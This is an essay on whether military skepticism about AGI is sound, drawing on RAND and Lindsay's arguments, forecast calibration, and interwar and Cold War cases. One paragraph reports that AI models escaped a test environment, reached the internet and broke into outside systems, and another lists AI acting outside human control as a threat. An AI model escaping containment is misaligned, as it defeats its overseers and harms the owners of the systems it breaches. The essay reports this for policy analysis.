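# Is Defense Skepticism About AGI Bureaucratic Failure or Sound Judgment?

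## What defense skepticism about AGI is and how to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Leading laboratories in the United States and China are trying to build it. Defense skepticism about AGI is the tendency of defense ministries, armed services, intelligence agencies and their official advisers to treat AGI as speculation, or as a faster form of the software they already buy. Most published arguments about this skepticism concern the United States.

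Critics of this skepticism compare it to how slowly some armies adopted the tank after the First World War. Its defenders point to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, as a case where officials needed more doubt. Both comparisons are persuasive because we know how those cases turned out, which we don't yet know about AGI. To judge the skeptics fairly, we have to start with what they doubt, why they doubt it, and how well the same kind of doubt has served across many cases.

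### What the term means

Congress put AGI into law in December 2025 without defining it. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), directs a committee of senior officials to make policy for AI systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence." The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem." The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced that July, described AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks." Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that the enacted law lacks this wording.

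OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a different test. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*).

These two definitions cover different systems. Suppose a system could do most desk work, including intelligence analysis, as well as a good professional, but only under close direction. It would meet the Senate's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires high autonomy and better-than-human results. OpenAI's definition is also commercial, and much of what a military cares about, such as planning a deception, has no obvious market price. Scholars haven't agreed on a definition either. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned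 the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors let each contributor choose a definition, and most of the definitions shared four elements that are loose but specific enough for a planner to use: useful tasks, performance at or above the human level, broad scope and some autonomy.

### Four attitudes under one name

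People called skeptics hold at least four different views, and evidence that would refute one may not refute the others.

Some people think AGI is impossible or a confused idea. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* traces doomsday scenarios about AGI to three connected fallacies, and its title suggests that the probability of AGI is zero. A 2025 commentary in The Dispatch takes a weaker, agnostic position, recommending humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. That leaves a planner with an unknown probability rather than zero.

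Others think AGI is possible but far off. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* bases this view on the many limitations of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An August 2024 Lawfare article cited a survey in which AI researchers, on average, didn't expect full labor automation to reach an even chance until the 2100s. Full automation is a harder target than AGI as the Senate bill defined it, and the survey predates the models of 2025 and 2026. This view is the most vulnerable of the four to new evidence because it includes a date.

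A third group objects to using AGI as a planning concept. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on its slow spread through society (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Someone who believes this can still expect AI to change warfare a great deal.

Hardly anyone defends the fourth attitude, that AGI is plausible but somebody else's job, in writing, but it shows in how officials act. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, said that officials across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies told him they fully understood how big AI would be, then named one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 percent in the next 18 months. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary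 of the Navy, gave an institutional reason in the same conversation. The Army attends to land and the Navy to the sea, but no service exists for cyber operations, so budgets and promotions give cyber too little weight. Officials in this position may not doubt the forecasts, so more persuasive forecasts would do little, but a new assignment of responsibility might help.

### The case for skepticism

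Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cybersecurity and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, states the skeptical view most bluntly. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero." His estimate depends on defining AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. The Senate bill required only that a system match or exceed them on most cognitive tasks, so a reader could share Lindsay's estimate and still give AGI as the bill defined it a substantial chance.

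His first argument concerns incentives. AI companies profit from excitement about AGI, and may also profit from safety rules that burden smaller competitors. Defense contractors and acquisition offices gain when they can warn of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race. Lindsay sees a precedent in cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic attack drew attention away from the duller and more common problem of espionage. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a Center Square commentary also carried by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly complains that alarm about AGI brings the laboratories more users, data and revenue.

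A motive for making a claim weakens it as evidence without making it false. If a company would announce that AGI is close whether or not its engineers thought so, an official learns very little from the announcement and needs some other way to find out.

Lindsay also finds contradictions in the AGI literature, such as in a posthumous book by Henry Kissinger and three co-authors. They expect AI both to determine world order and to destabilize it. They also expect it to leave leaders unable to trust the intelligence they receive while machines kill with great certainty. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Still, this seems the weakest part of Lindsay's case. Writers who sketch several possible futures will often sketch incompatible ones, and confusion about a technology's consequences is weak evidence about whether the technology is coming.

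Lindsay's argument about judgment has more substance. Military officers describe decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors have automated much of the observing, and weapons some of the acting, but Lindsay holds that people still supply the goals, values and meaning at every step, and that current AI has nothing at stake and cannot make commitments. He may be right, but a country could still lose badly to an opponent whose machines only found software flaws faster than anyone could repair them, while people chose every target.

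Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn make a more practical case in an essay that Vandenbroeck reproduces as *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. They argue that researchers cannot agree on what would count as AGI, so a policy of racing to build it has no firm basis. They also argue that the first to invent a technology rarely keeps the advantage for long. Nikolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the American company Ford was the first to dominate the car market, thanks to its production methods. Horowitz and Kahn want Washington to spend on training, data, computing power and procurement so that agencies can use the AI that already exists. They list failings of the models of 2025, such as shallow reasoning and the lack of long-term memory, but their argument does not depend on them. They object to pursuing AGI in a way that crowds out adoption,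 but they do not tell officials to stop thinking about AGI.

That point about adoption is the skeptics' strongest premise. It holds whether AGI arrives in two years or never, and the leading advocates of planning for AGI accept it.

### The case for planning anyway

Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, put the opposing view to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asks what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He names five problems that AGI might bring:

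- a sudden "wonder weapon," for example a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back
- a broader shift in national power toward the states that adopt AGI well
- help for nonexperts who want to build dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act on their own, outside human control
- instability as states and companies race one another.

Mitre's and Horowitz's camps are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. On the second problem, Mitre cites Horowitz's earlier work to support the claim that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. They also co-edited the RAND and Perry World House volume.

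Other specialists dispute parts of the list. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such a plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, randomize its movements or disconnect its systems from outside networks. He worries more about individuals and small groups with weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders who believe a rival is close to such a strike may attack first, even if they are wrong. If Mueller is right, even a defense ministry that thinks AGI impossible has reason to find out what its adversaries believe.

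The fourth problem is no longer entirely hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained access to the internet and broken into outside systems. This happened without any agreement that AGI had arrived. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS treat the episode as a warning to Washington.

This is close to what Danzig had been arguing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, Danzig (2025) warns that officials urgently need to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. He reasons that AI automates both the attack and the defense of software, which gives whoever moves first a large but temporary advantage. A state that repairs its systems before others learn to attack them is far better off than one that starts a year later. Yet Danzig, a sharp critic of Pentagon inertia, is also an AGI skeptic of the third kind.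 He doubts the concept of AGI, and told ChinaTalk that AI progress is "spiky," fast in some tasks and slow in others, and that officials use the prospect of AGI as an excuse not to act now. He had seen the same attitude in the 1990s, when some members of the Joint Staff resisted anthrax vaccination because they preferred to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat.

Some writers go much further than RAND does. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to surpass human cognitive ability within a decade and to immediately and totally disrupt strategic thought. He proposes "techno-eschatology," a term similar to one Lindsay uses as an insult, as a new philosophy of war.

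Mitre and Predd don't need such a prediction. Their strongest argument is that planning is worthwhile even if the date is unknown, because AGI is plausible and its consequences would be profound. On The Trajectory, an interview podcast, Predd said leaders should treat AGI as technically credible, deeply uncertain, and transformational if it arrives. The argument's weakness is that many catastrophes are plausible and profound, and no ministry can prepare for them all. At some point planners have to estimate how probable AGI is, and the probability that justifies an action depends on what the action costs. Much of what Mitre recommends is inexpensive: understand the technology, let operators experiment with it, and write contingency plans.

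### Calibration

An institution facing an uncertain technology can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is costly action on a technology or threat that does not arrive as claimed, and a late response is failure to act in time on one that does. The first definition is limited to costly action because a ministry that spends a little on contingency plans is buying insurance, which few people would call a false alarm even if the threat never arrives.

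Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Imagine an intelligence office that examines 20 alarming claims about new technology and gives each a 10 percent chance of coming true within ten years. If the office is well calibrated, about two will come true. If six do, it was very probably too skeptical: with true chances of 10 percent, six or more would come true only about 1 percent of the time. If none do, that proves little, because the same office would see no arrivals at all about 12 percent of the time. (These sums treat the claims as independent. Real technologies often arrive in clusters, which makes the record even harder to read.)

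If a journalist discovers that the office had rated one of the two claims that came true at 10 percent, and that the country was not ready, it will look like a scandal. Yet a perfectly calibrated office would produce two such stories for every 20 claims it rated at 10 percent. Similarly, if it gives threats a 70 percent chance, three in ten will fail to appear. A single late response or false alarm therefore cannot show whether an institution is calibrated, unless the institution had claimed near certainty. Lindsay comes close to claiming that. The arrival of AGI on his definition before 2041 would count heavily against him, while its absence would barely count against Mitre, who claimed only that it was plausible. Lindsay deserves credit as a forecaster for making a claim that events can refute.

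Good judgment also requires telling likelier claims from less likely ones, which calibration alone does not measure. The office in the example gave every claim the same 10 percent, and it could have done so without reading any of them. Suppose a second office studied the same 20 claims, gave four of them a 50 percent chance and the rest close to zero, and saw two of the four come true. Both offices are calibrated, but only the second identified which claims deserved more attention. The Brier score captures this difference by averaging the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. The first office scores 0.09 and the second about 0.05.

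An official can be right out of habit rather than judgment. One who dismisses every claim of revolutionary technology will be right most of the time if most such claims fail, but will learn nothing from being right. The habit fails on the rare claim that deserves belief, which is the one that matters. Reflexive alarm has the opposite flaw, because it accepts the claims that fail along with those that deserve belief. To tell habit from judgment, an outsider needs to know whether the official ever treated a strong claim differently from a weak one, and whether the official could have said beforehand what evidence would change the answer.

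### Reading the historical record

Past cases can supply that information if one asks the same four questions of each.

Judging skepticism requires knowing what people claimed and what interests they had. A tank skeptic may have been wrong to doubt that tanks would matter but right to doubt that they would win wars alone. AI companies have products to sell, and the military services have existing programs to protect. Donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn help fund RAND's work on AGI, although RAND says they have no influence over its findings.

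*What evidence existed at the time?* Later events cannot count, however obvious they now make the answer seem.

*What changed minds?* A test result, a rival's success, a defeat or a new minister can reverse a policy, but only some of these are evidence that the earlier view was mistaken.

*How much harm did the error do?* Losing a war is worse than wasting money, so an institution may reasonably accept several errors that waste money to avoid one that loses a war.

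Even careful answers will mislead if the cases are a biased sample, and the famous cases are biased because people remember them for going badly. Suppose that officials dismissed 200 proposed technologies over a century and were wrong about 10. If historians wrote one book about each of eight mistakes and four of the 190 sound dismissals, someone who read all twelve books would conclude that official skepticism is wrong two times out of three, when the true rate is one in twenty. The bias can also run the other way, because an expensive program that failed leaves a record of hearings and audits, while a cheap precaution that worked may leave almost no record.

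Both sides of the AGI debate draw on samples of this kind. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) opens with the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all shocks that upset a president's plans. The skeptical article in Lawfare recalls the red scares and the domino theory, fears that did great harm. Both lists are accurate, but neither includes the cases needed to estimate how often such warnings prove right. A better sample would be a large set of predictions recorded before the outcomes were known and kept whether or not they came true.

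## Tanks, aircraft carriers and radar between the world wars

Critics of AGI skepticism take their favorite example, the tank, from the years between 1919 and 1939. The armed services had to judge several machines that the First World War had introduced or suggested, with little money and without knowing who the next enemy would be. Some services were too skeptical. But they also greatly overestimated the danger of bombing, and Britain's Air Ministry, which was behind that error, made one of the best decisions of the period when it paid for radar.

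### Tanks

On May 1, 1927, the British Army formed the Experimental Mechanized Force, the world's first armored formation of its kind. The brigade combined tanks and armored cars with machine-gunners in trucks and artillery that could keep up with them, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) joined its exercises. For two years it maneuvered against traditional infantry and cavalry and easily outpaced them. The Army renamed it the Armoured Force in 1928 and disbanded it in February 1929.

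The officers who disbanded the force had reasons that made sense in 1929, even though the decision looks like the bureaucratic failure the critics describe. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from owning tanks, the British government told the services to assume that no major war would come for ten years, and the Army spent much of its time policing an empire. The Army also didn't give up on tanks, and in 1931 Charles Broad directed a brigade of them by radio.

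The Army gradually gave up combining tanks, infantry and guns. It dropped the Birch gun, a workable self-propelled gun of 1925, because senior officers thought it expensive and unnecessary. In 1934 George Lindsay led an improvised mechanized division in a large exercise, and by most accounts the directing staff imposed conditions that handicapped him badly, partly to restore the confidence of the infantry and cavalry. The exercise hurt Lindsay's reputation and weakened the case for formations in which the three arms moved together.

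When Germany couldn't legally have tanks, its officers studied them by reading British manuals and accounts of British exercises, practicing with dummy tanks, and training secretly in the Soviet Union. In 1935 Germany formed its first three panzer divisions, which combined tanks with motorized infantry, artillery, engineers and signals troops. Much of their doctrine was older. In 1918 the German army had taught its assault infantry to exploit gaps without waiting for orders, and the panzer divisions did the same at higher speed.

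When Germany attacked in May 1940, it had about 2,400 tanks. France alone had more than 3,000, and many of them were better. More than half of the German tanks were light models, and the lightest, the Panzer I, carried only machine guns. The French Char B1 had 60 millimeters of armor, which the standard German 37-millimeter gun could rarely penetrate from the front. At the village of Stonne, one Char B1 destroyed 13 German tanks and survived about 140 hits.

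France lost in six weeks anyway. In most French tanks the commander sat alone in the turret and had to load, aim and fire the gun while looking for the enemy and directing his crew. Most of the light tanks had no radio, whereas nearly all German tanks could at least receive voice orders. The French army had spread out many of its tanks to support infantry, and its doctrine of "methodical battle" called for advances in planned stages under central control, so its armored divisions often reached the fighting late and a few units at a time. Even the German breakthrough at Sedan began with infantry and engineers crossing the Meuse in rubber boats under cover of heavy air attack, and most of the tanks crossed later.

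France believed in tanks and bought them in large numbers, but it lost to an army that had fewer and had reorganized around them. This history supports Horowitz and Kahn, who want the Pentagon to concentrate on adopting AI, at least as well as it supports the people who accuse the Pentagon of disbelief.

### Aircraft carriers

Brigadier General William Mitchell of the US Army Air Service claimed that bombers had made battleships obsolete. In July 1921, off the coast of Virginia, his crews sank the *Ostfriesland*, a former German battleship, with 2,000-pound bombs. The ship was at anchor, with nobody aboard to steer it, shoot back or pump out water. Mitchell's crews also skipped the pauses the Navy had wanted for inspecting the damage.

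Mitchell's test was good evidence that large bombs could sink a capital ship, which many naval officers had doubted. It was almost no evidence for his broader claim, because the target was anchored and silent, so the test couldn't show whether bombers could hit a ship that was moving and firing at them. (Modern AI trials such as AlphaDogfight, a simulated air-combat contest, raise the same difficulty.) Later evidence was mixed. At Midway in 1942, American B-17s bombed the Japanese carriers from high altitude and hit none of them, while Navy dive bombers sank four. But Japanese land-based aircraft had sunk two British capital ships at sea in December 1941, mostly with torpedoes, so an officer who dismissed Mitchell altogether because the test was unfair would also have been wrong.

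The US Navy had a selfish reason to take aviation seriously, since Mitchell wanted a single air force that would absorb the Navy's planes. In 1921 it created a Bureau of Aeronautics under Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain who ran the bureau until he died in 1933. Moffett oversaw the design and purchase of aircraft and worked to give naval fliers a career. In 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, so an ambitious young officer could fly without giving up hope of high command.

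Meanwhile, the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, was simulating carrier battles in war games, which it began before the Navy had a carrier. Players found that sending a few aircraft at a time accomplished little, but that one massed strike could wreck the enemy's flight decks before the enemy launched its planes. The number of planes a carrier could launch at once therefore mattered more than almost anything else about it.

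Joseph Reeves, who had studied and taught at the College, took that idea to sea when he became commander of the fleet's aircraft squadrons in 1925. The Navy's only carrier, a converted coal ship named USS *Langley*, was operating fewer than 15 aircraft. Reeves drilled the deck crews to launch and land planes at shorter intervals. The crews learned to park planes at the forward end of the deck instead of lowering each one to the hangar before the next landed. A barrier protected the parked planes by stopping any incoming plane that missed the arresting wires. Within a few years, mostly through practice, *Langley* was operating about 40 aircraft.

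The Navy also tested its ideas in the Fleet Problems, 21 large exercises between 1923 and 1940 in which opposing commanders chose their own moves. In Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, Reeves took the new carrier USS *Saratoga* away from the main fleet with a single cruiser as escort, approached the Panama Canal from the south and launched about 70 aircraft before dawn. The aircraft surprised the defenders, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed locks on the canal but that the defenders then sank *Saratoga*. Both rulings were useful because they showed that a carrier could do great damage at long range but could not survive long if surface warships or submarines found it. Most American admirals still expected battleships to decide the next war. But by 1941 the Navy had large carriers, trained crews and officers who knew how to use them, so it could shift quickly to relying on carriers.

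Britain had started ahead. In 1918 the Royal Navy put into service the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, but in the same year the government merged the naval air service into the new RAF. The RAF controlled the Navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period and cared more about bombers, and few officers with flying experience rose high in the Navy. The government decided in 1937 to return naval aviation to the Admiralty, and the transfer took effect in 1939. By then the fleet's main strike aircraft was the Swordfish, a slow biplane, and British carriers embarked far fewer planes than American ones. RAF control was only part of the cause. British designers expected carriers to fight within reach of land-based bombers, so in the late 1930s they gave up hangar space for armored decks. The Swordfish also did well when used boldly. In November 1940, 21 of them put three Italian battleships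 out of action at Taranto.

### Radar

In 1934 the RAF tested Britain's defenses with mock raids on London. Penley's *Early Radar History* records that well over half of the bombers reached their targets unopposed, even though the defenders knew the routes and targets in advance. The Army hoped to gain warning time with huge concrete mirrors that focused the sound of distant engines onto microphones. A passing milk cart ruined a demonstration of one at Romney Marsh for Air Marshal Hugh Dowding.

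A. P. Rowe, an assistant in the Air Ministry's research office, was worried enough to collect every file the ministry had on air defense. There were only 53, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, and most were about sound mirrors and barrage balloons. He told his director, H. E. Wimperis, that unless scientists found a new method of air defense, Britain was likely to lose any war that began within the next ten years. Wimperis proposed a committee of outside scientists, and the ministry set one up under the chemist Henry Tizard.

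At the time many people believed in, or at least hoped for, a "death ray" that could disable an aircraft or its pilot. According to Van der Kloot's *AV Hill and the Death Ray*, Wimperis took the physiologist A. V. Hill to lunch on October 14, 1934, and asked whether such a weapon was feasible. The question went to Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station at Slough, and he passed it, thinly disguised, to his assistant Arnold Wilkins. According to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*, Watson-Watt asked how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of 5 kilometers. Wilkins guessed that the water stood for an airman's blood.

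The answer ruled the weapon out. Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, calculates that warming a pilot by 2°C would take about 5 gigawatts into a simple antenna. Hanbury Brown (1994), in *Robert Watson-Watt, the Father of Radar* (reprinted in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*), gives 30 megawatts for a pilot only 600 meters away who stays in the beam for ten minutes. The figures are consistent because the lower one assumes an antenna that concentrates the beam by a factor of about 160 (22 decibels), and 5 gigawatts divided by 160 is roughly 31 megawatts. Nobody could generate anything near that much power, and the aircraft's metal skin would have shielded the crew anyway.

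Watson-Watt could have stopped there. Instead he added that his station was turning to the "still difficult, but less unpromising" problem of detecting aircraft by radio. Wilkins had remembered that Post Office engineers noticed disturbances in radio reception when aircraft flew past. If an aircraft reflected enough energy to disturb a telephone link, a receiver might be able to find it. Austin reconstructs the calculation that followed:

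1. A metal bomber with a 25-meter wingspan acts as an efficient antenna for radio waves twice that length, 50 meters. Suppose it flies 6 kilometers up and 6 kilometers away, which puts it about 8.5 kilometers from the transmitter in a straight line.
2. A simple antenna produces a field, in volts per meter, of 60 times its current in amperes divided by the distance in meters. At a height of 18 meters, reflection from the ground doubles the field in the direction of the bomber. For each ampere in the antenna, the field at the bomber is therefore 120 / 8,500, or about 14 millivolts per meter.
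3. That field drives a current of about 1.5 milliamperes through the wings.
4. The wings radiate the energy again, and a field of about 15 microvolts per meter gets back to the ground.
5. Short-wave broadcasting stations already put about 15 amperes into their antennas, which raises the returning field to about 0.2 millivolts per meter. Watson-Watt allowed generously for losses and promised a tenth of a millivolt.

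Ordinary receivers could pick up a signal of that strength. Watson-Watt admitted he was nervous that he and Wilkins had "a factor of ten wrong", but thought that even an error that large would not be fatal. The calculation also gave Dowding a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

Dowding was interested but wanted a simple demonstration before he committed scarce money. Wilkins suggested using an existing transmitter, the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry. On February 26, 1935, two weeks after Watson-Watt's first draft, a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the station's beam while Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe watched a cathode-ray tube several kilometers away. They had set up two antennas so that signals arriving directly from Daventry canceled out and left the trace flat. Signals reflected from the bomber arrived at a different angle, so they did not cancel and the trace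 moved. It moved for about four minutes on each of three passes, and the Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft* gives a range of 13 kilometers (8 miles).

Dowding initially granted £10,000. Austin writes that he released the money before the flight, but Penley says that he held it back until the test had succeeded, and Bournemouth University agrees that the grant depended on the result. If Penley is right, the officials got their first real evidence for little more than the cost of a flight and a van full of borrowed equipment.

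The test proved less than later legend suggests. It used a continuous signal, so it could not measure the bomber's distance, and it did not show the bomber's height or how to guide a fighter to it, though nobody had claimed that it would. The scientists took up those problems one at a time. They had moved to Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, by May 1935, and Penley reports that they were soon detecting aircraft at 17 miles and by July at 40. The government then authorized five stations, and the one at Bawdsey was working by August 1936. The network, called Chain Home, had twenty stations operating along the south and east coasts by Good Friday 1939.

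The radar network also needed an organization to act on its reports. In 1936 Tizard persuaded the RAF to practice interceptions at Biggin Hill, before it had a working chain of stations. The trials convinced him that controllers could guide fighters to mass raids by day but not to scattered bombers at night, so he pressed for radar sets small enough to fit in an aircraft. Meanwhile the RAF arranged for the coastal stations to telephone their plots to a central operations room, where staff combined them with reports from ground observers. Germany also had working radar when the war began. As with tanks, the advantage depended on organization as well as the machine, and Britain could get a radar plot to a fighter pilot in time for him to use it.

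The scientists were right to dismiss the death ray, but they would have missed radar if they had stopped there. The extravagant claim was worth a few hours of arithmetic, partly because working through it led them to ask what weaker radio waves could do.

### Forecasts of deaths from bombing

Rowe's alarm about air defense came out of a much wider fear of bombing. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", and ministries planned for a catastrophe. They estimated casualties by multiplying the tons of bombs an enemy could drop by the number of casualties per ton.

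The second number came from very little data. German raids killed 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the British official history of wartime social policy, puts the national rate at 16 casualties (killed or injured) per ton of bombs. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's planning staff, used the higher rate from sixteen night raids on London, which was 52 per ton. It rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

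A later chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, disputes this figure in a footnote. The Air Staff counted 1,088 casualties from 21 tons of bombs, while the official history of the air war gives about 24.5 tons. The count included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Two raids accounted for more than 40 percent of the total. Excluding the shell and shelter casualties and using the higher tonnage lowers the rate to about 38 per ton. The assumption about deaths was also too high on the Air Staff's own evidence, since a quarter of the casualties (270 of 1,088) had died.

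Officials kept multiplying the expected tonnage of bombs by 50 to estimate casualties as the tonnage grew. In 1924 the Air Staff thought an enemy might drop 100 tons on London in the first day. By 1934 its estimate of the maximum daily load had risen to 150 tons, and by 1937 to 644, with a possible opening blow of 3,500. A committee studying compensation in 1937 assumed 60 days of attack, 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. By then, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier had come from, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute Air Staff figures.

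In late 1938 the government's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted an even higher rate, 72 casualties per ton, from reports of a few raids on Barcelona in which 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole war in Barcelona, which covered 730 tons and gave a rate of 17. It is unclear whether every office that needed the new figure saw it. *Arithmetic of Stress*, another chapter of the official history, compares the forecasts with what happened:

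| Source of the rate | Killed per ton | All casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|
| London night raids, 1917–18, as the Air Staff counted them | 13 | 52 |
| Air Staff planning figure, 1924 | 17 | 50 |
| Selected Barcelona raids, March 1938 | 24 | 72 |
| Barcelona, nearly the whole war | 3.5 | 17 |
| Large British cities, night raids of 1940–41 | 4 to 5 | 15 to 20 |

Before the war began, Whitehall had a figure that turned out to be almost exactly right, but the planning figures overstated deaths per ton by a factor of about four or five. During the entire war, bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, a tenth of the number the compensation committee had assumed for the first 60 days.

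The gap is partly due to good preparation, since shelters and evacuation saved lives, and partly due to the German air force attacking a year later and less heavily than the planners feared. But *Arithmetic of Stress* also blames uncritical use of the historical evidence and a lack of research. The government had paid for years of work on poison gas but would not pay for studies of what high-explosive bombs do until the mid-1930s, and it had no test of bombing's effects equivalent to the Daventry flight.

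The forecasts did harm beyond frightening people. The Ministry of Health sent out a million burial forms in April 1939, and the War Office discussed using 17,000 troops to control panicking crowds. A committee of psychiatrists expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones by three to one, but no such wave of breakdowns came. Officials gave little thought to people who would survive but lose their homes. The bombs drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed, and the scale of the problem surprised the authorities. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" if they quarreled with Hitler. It is hard to measure how much that fear affected the policy of appeasement, but it must have made concessions look more attractive.

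This was threat inflation, though nobody had to lie. The planners had a duty to consider the worst case, and over fifteen years other officials came to treat it as the expected case. One good result was that the same dread of bombers made the Air Ministry willing to listen to Rowe. A calmer ministry might have estimated casualties better but started on radar later.

### Why some services learned faster

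In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Barry Posen argues that military organizations seldom change unless civilian leaders push them. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the theory, civilians lack military expertise, so they rely on mavericks, officers who already want change and can turn a political demand into doctrine.

British air defense fits Posen's theory well. Civilian scientists did much of the early work, and in 1937 a civilian minister, Thomas Inskip, made the RAF give fighters more priority than its leaders wanted. American carriers fit badly because, although Congress helped by passing the 1926 law, the main push came from inside the Navy. Moffett and Reeves were respected officers with battleship careers rather than mavericks. Germany's tanks are also an awkward case, because Hitler supported the panzer divisions but the army had been developing mobile warfare for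 more than a decade before he took power.

Stephen Rosen developed his theory in response to gaps in Posen's cases. In *Winning the Next War* he argues that peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers adopt a new way of fighting and create a promotion path for younger officers who practice it. Another article in Small Wars Journal calls this a bottom-up theory, which is misleading, because the younger officers depend on senior ones to create that path. Moffett's Navy fits the theory almost perfectly, but radar does not. Its inventors were scientists who did not need promotion in the RAF, and it went from a calculation to a chain of stations in four years, too fast for a new generation of officers to rise. British armor is also hard to explain with Rosen's theory. Britain had a separate Royal Tank Corps from 1923, and some of its officers commanded brigades, yet the Army as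 a whole did not follow them.

The historians Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, who edited *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), give more weight to honest experiment: realistic exercises, candid reports, and commanders who accept unwelcome results. This explains the War College games, *Langley* and the Biggin Hill trials. It also helps explain the bombing forecasts, in which officials repeated a number for years without testing it. But the British Army's Experimental Mechanized Force was also an honest experiment, the first of its kind, and the British learned less from it than the Germans who read about it. Someone must also have the authority and a reason to act on the result, as Dowding did in 1935. The British tank officers of 1929 could show that their force worked but lacked the authority to make the Army keep it.

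All three theories concentrate on leaders and headquarters, and there is still little research on innovation by troops in the field. During the Spanish Civil War, German crews found that their 88-millimeter anti-aircraft gun was very good at destroying tanks. A German army review in 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose, but the crews kept using it that way. In May 1940, when British tanks counterattacked near Arras and the standard anti-tank guns failed to stop them, Erwin Rommel's division fired its 88s at them.

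## Cold War alarms about Soviet weapons technology

Between the wars, navies and air ministries could test ideas themselves, at sea or with a borrowed bomber and transmitter. After 1945 the United States also had to judge weapons that the Soviet Union was developing in places Americans could not visit. Its intelligence agencies repeatedly credited the Soviets with bombers and missiles that did not exist. But the first Soviet atomic bomb surprised them, and for years they underestimated the size of the Soviet biological weapons program.

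### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new heavy jet bomber, the Bison, past a reviewing stand in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past more than once in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some of any air force's planes are always out of service, analysts assumed the Soviets might own 40. American advocates of air power had been warning of a bomber gap since 1948, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts that the display intensified their push for higher production.

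John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared two of the resulting estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 estimate put the Soviet force in 1959 at 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers, and the 1958 estimate put it at 100 to 150. The Soviets eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of the propeller-driven Bears in service. Analysts had been closer in 1954, before the display, when they projected about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959.

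The U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The Air Force then claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, but a history of the U-2 reproduced in the C&E Museum's *Metz, France* reports that photographs from the July missions over nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons. That summer, before analysts had finished studying the photographs, Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force budget. Despite the photographs, the agencies kept overstating Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957.

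### The missile gap

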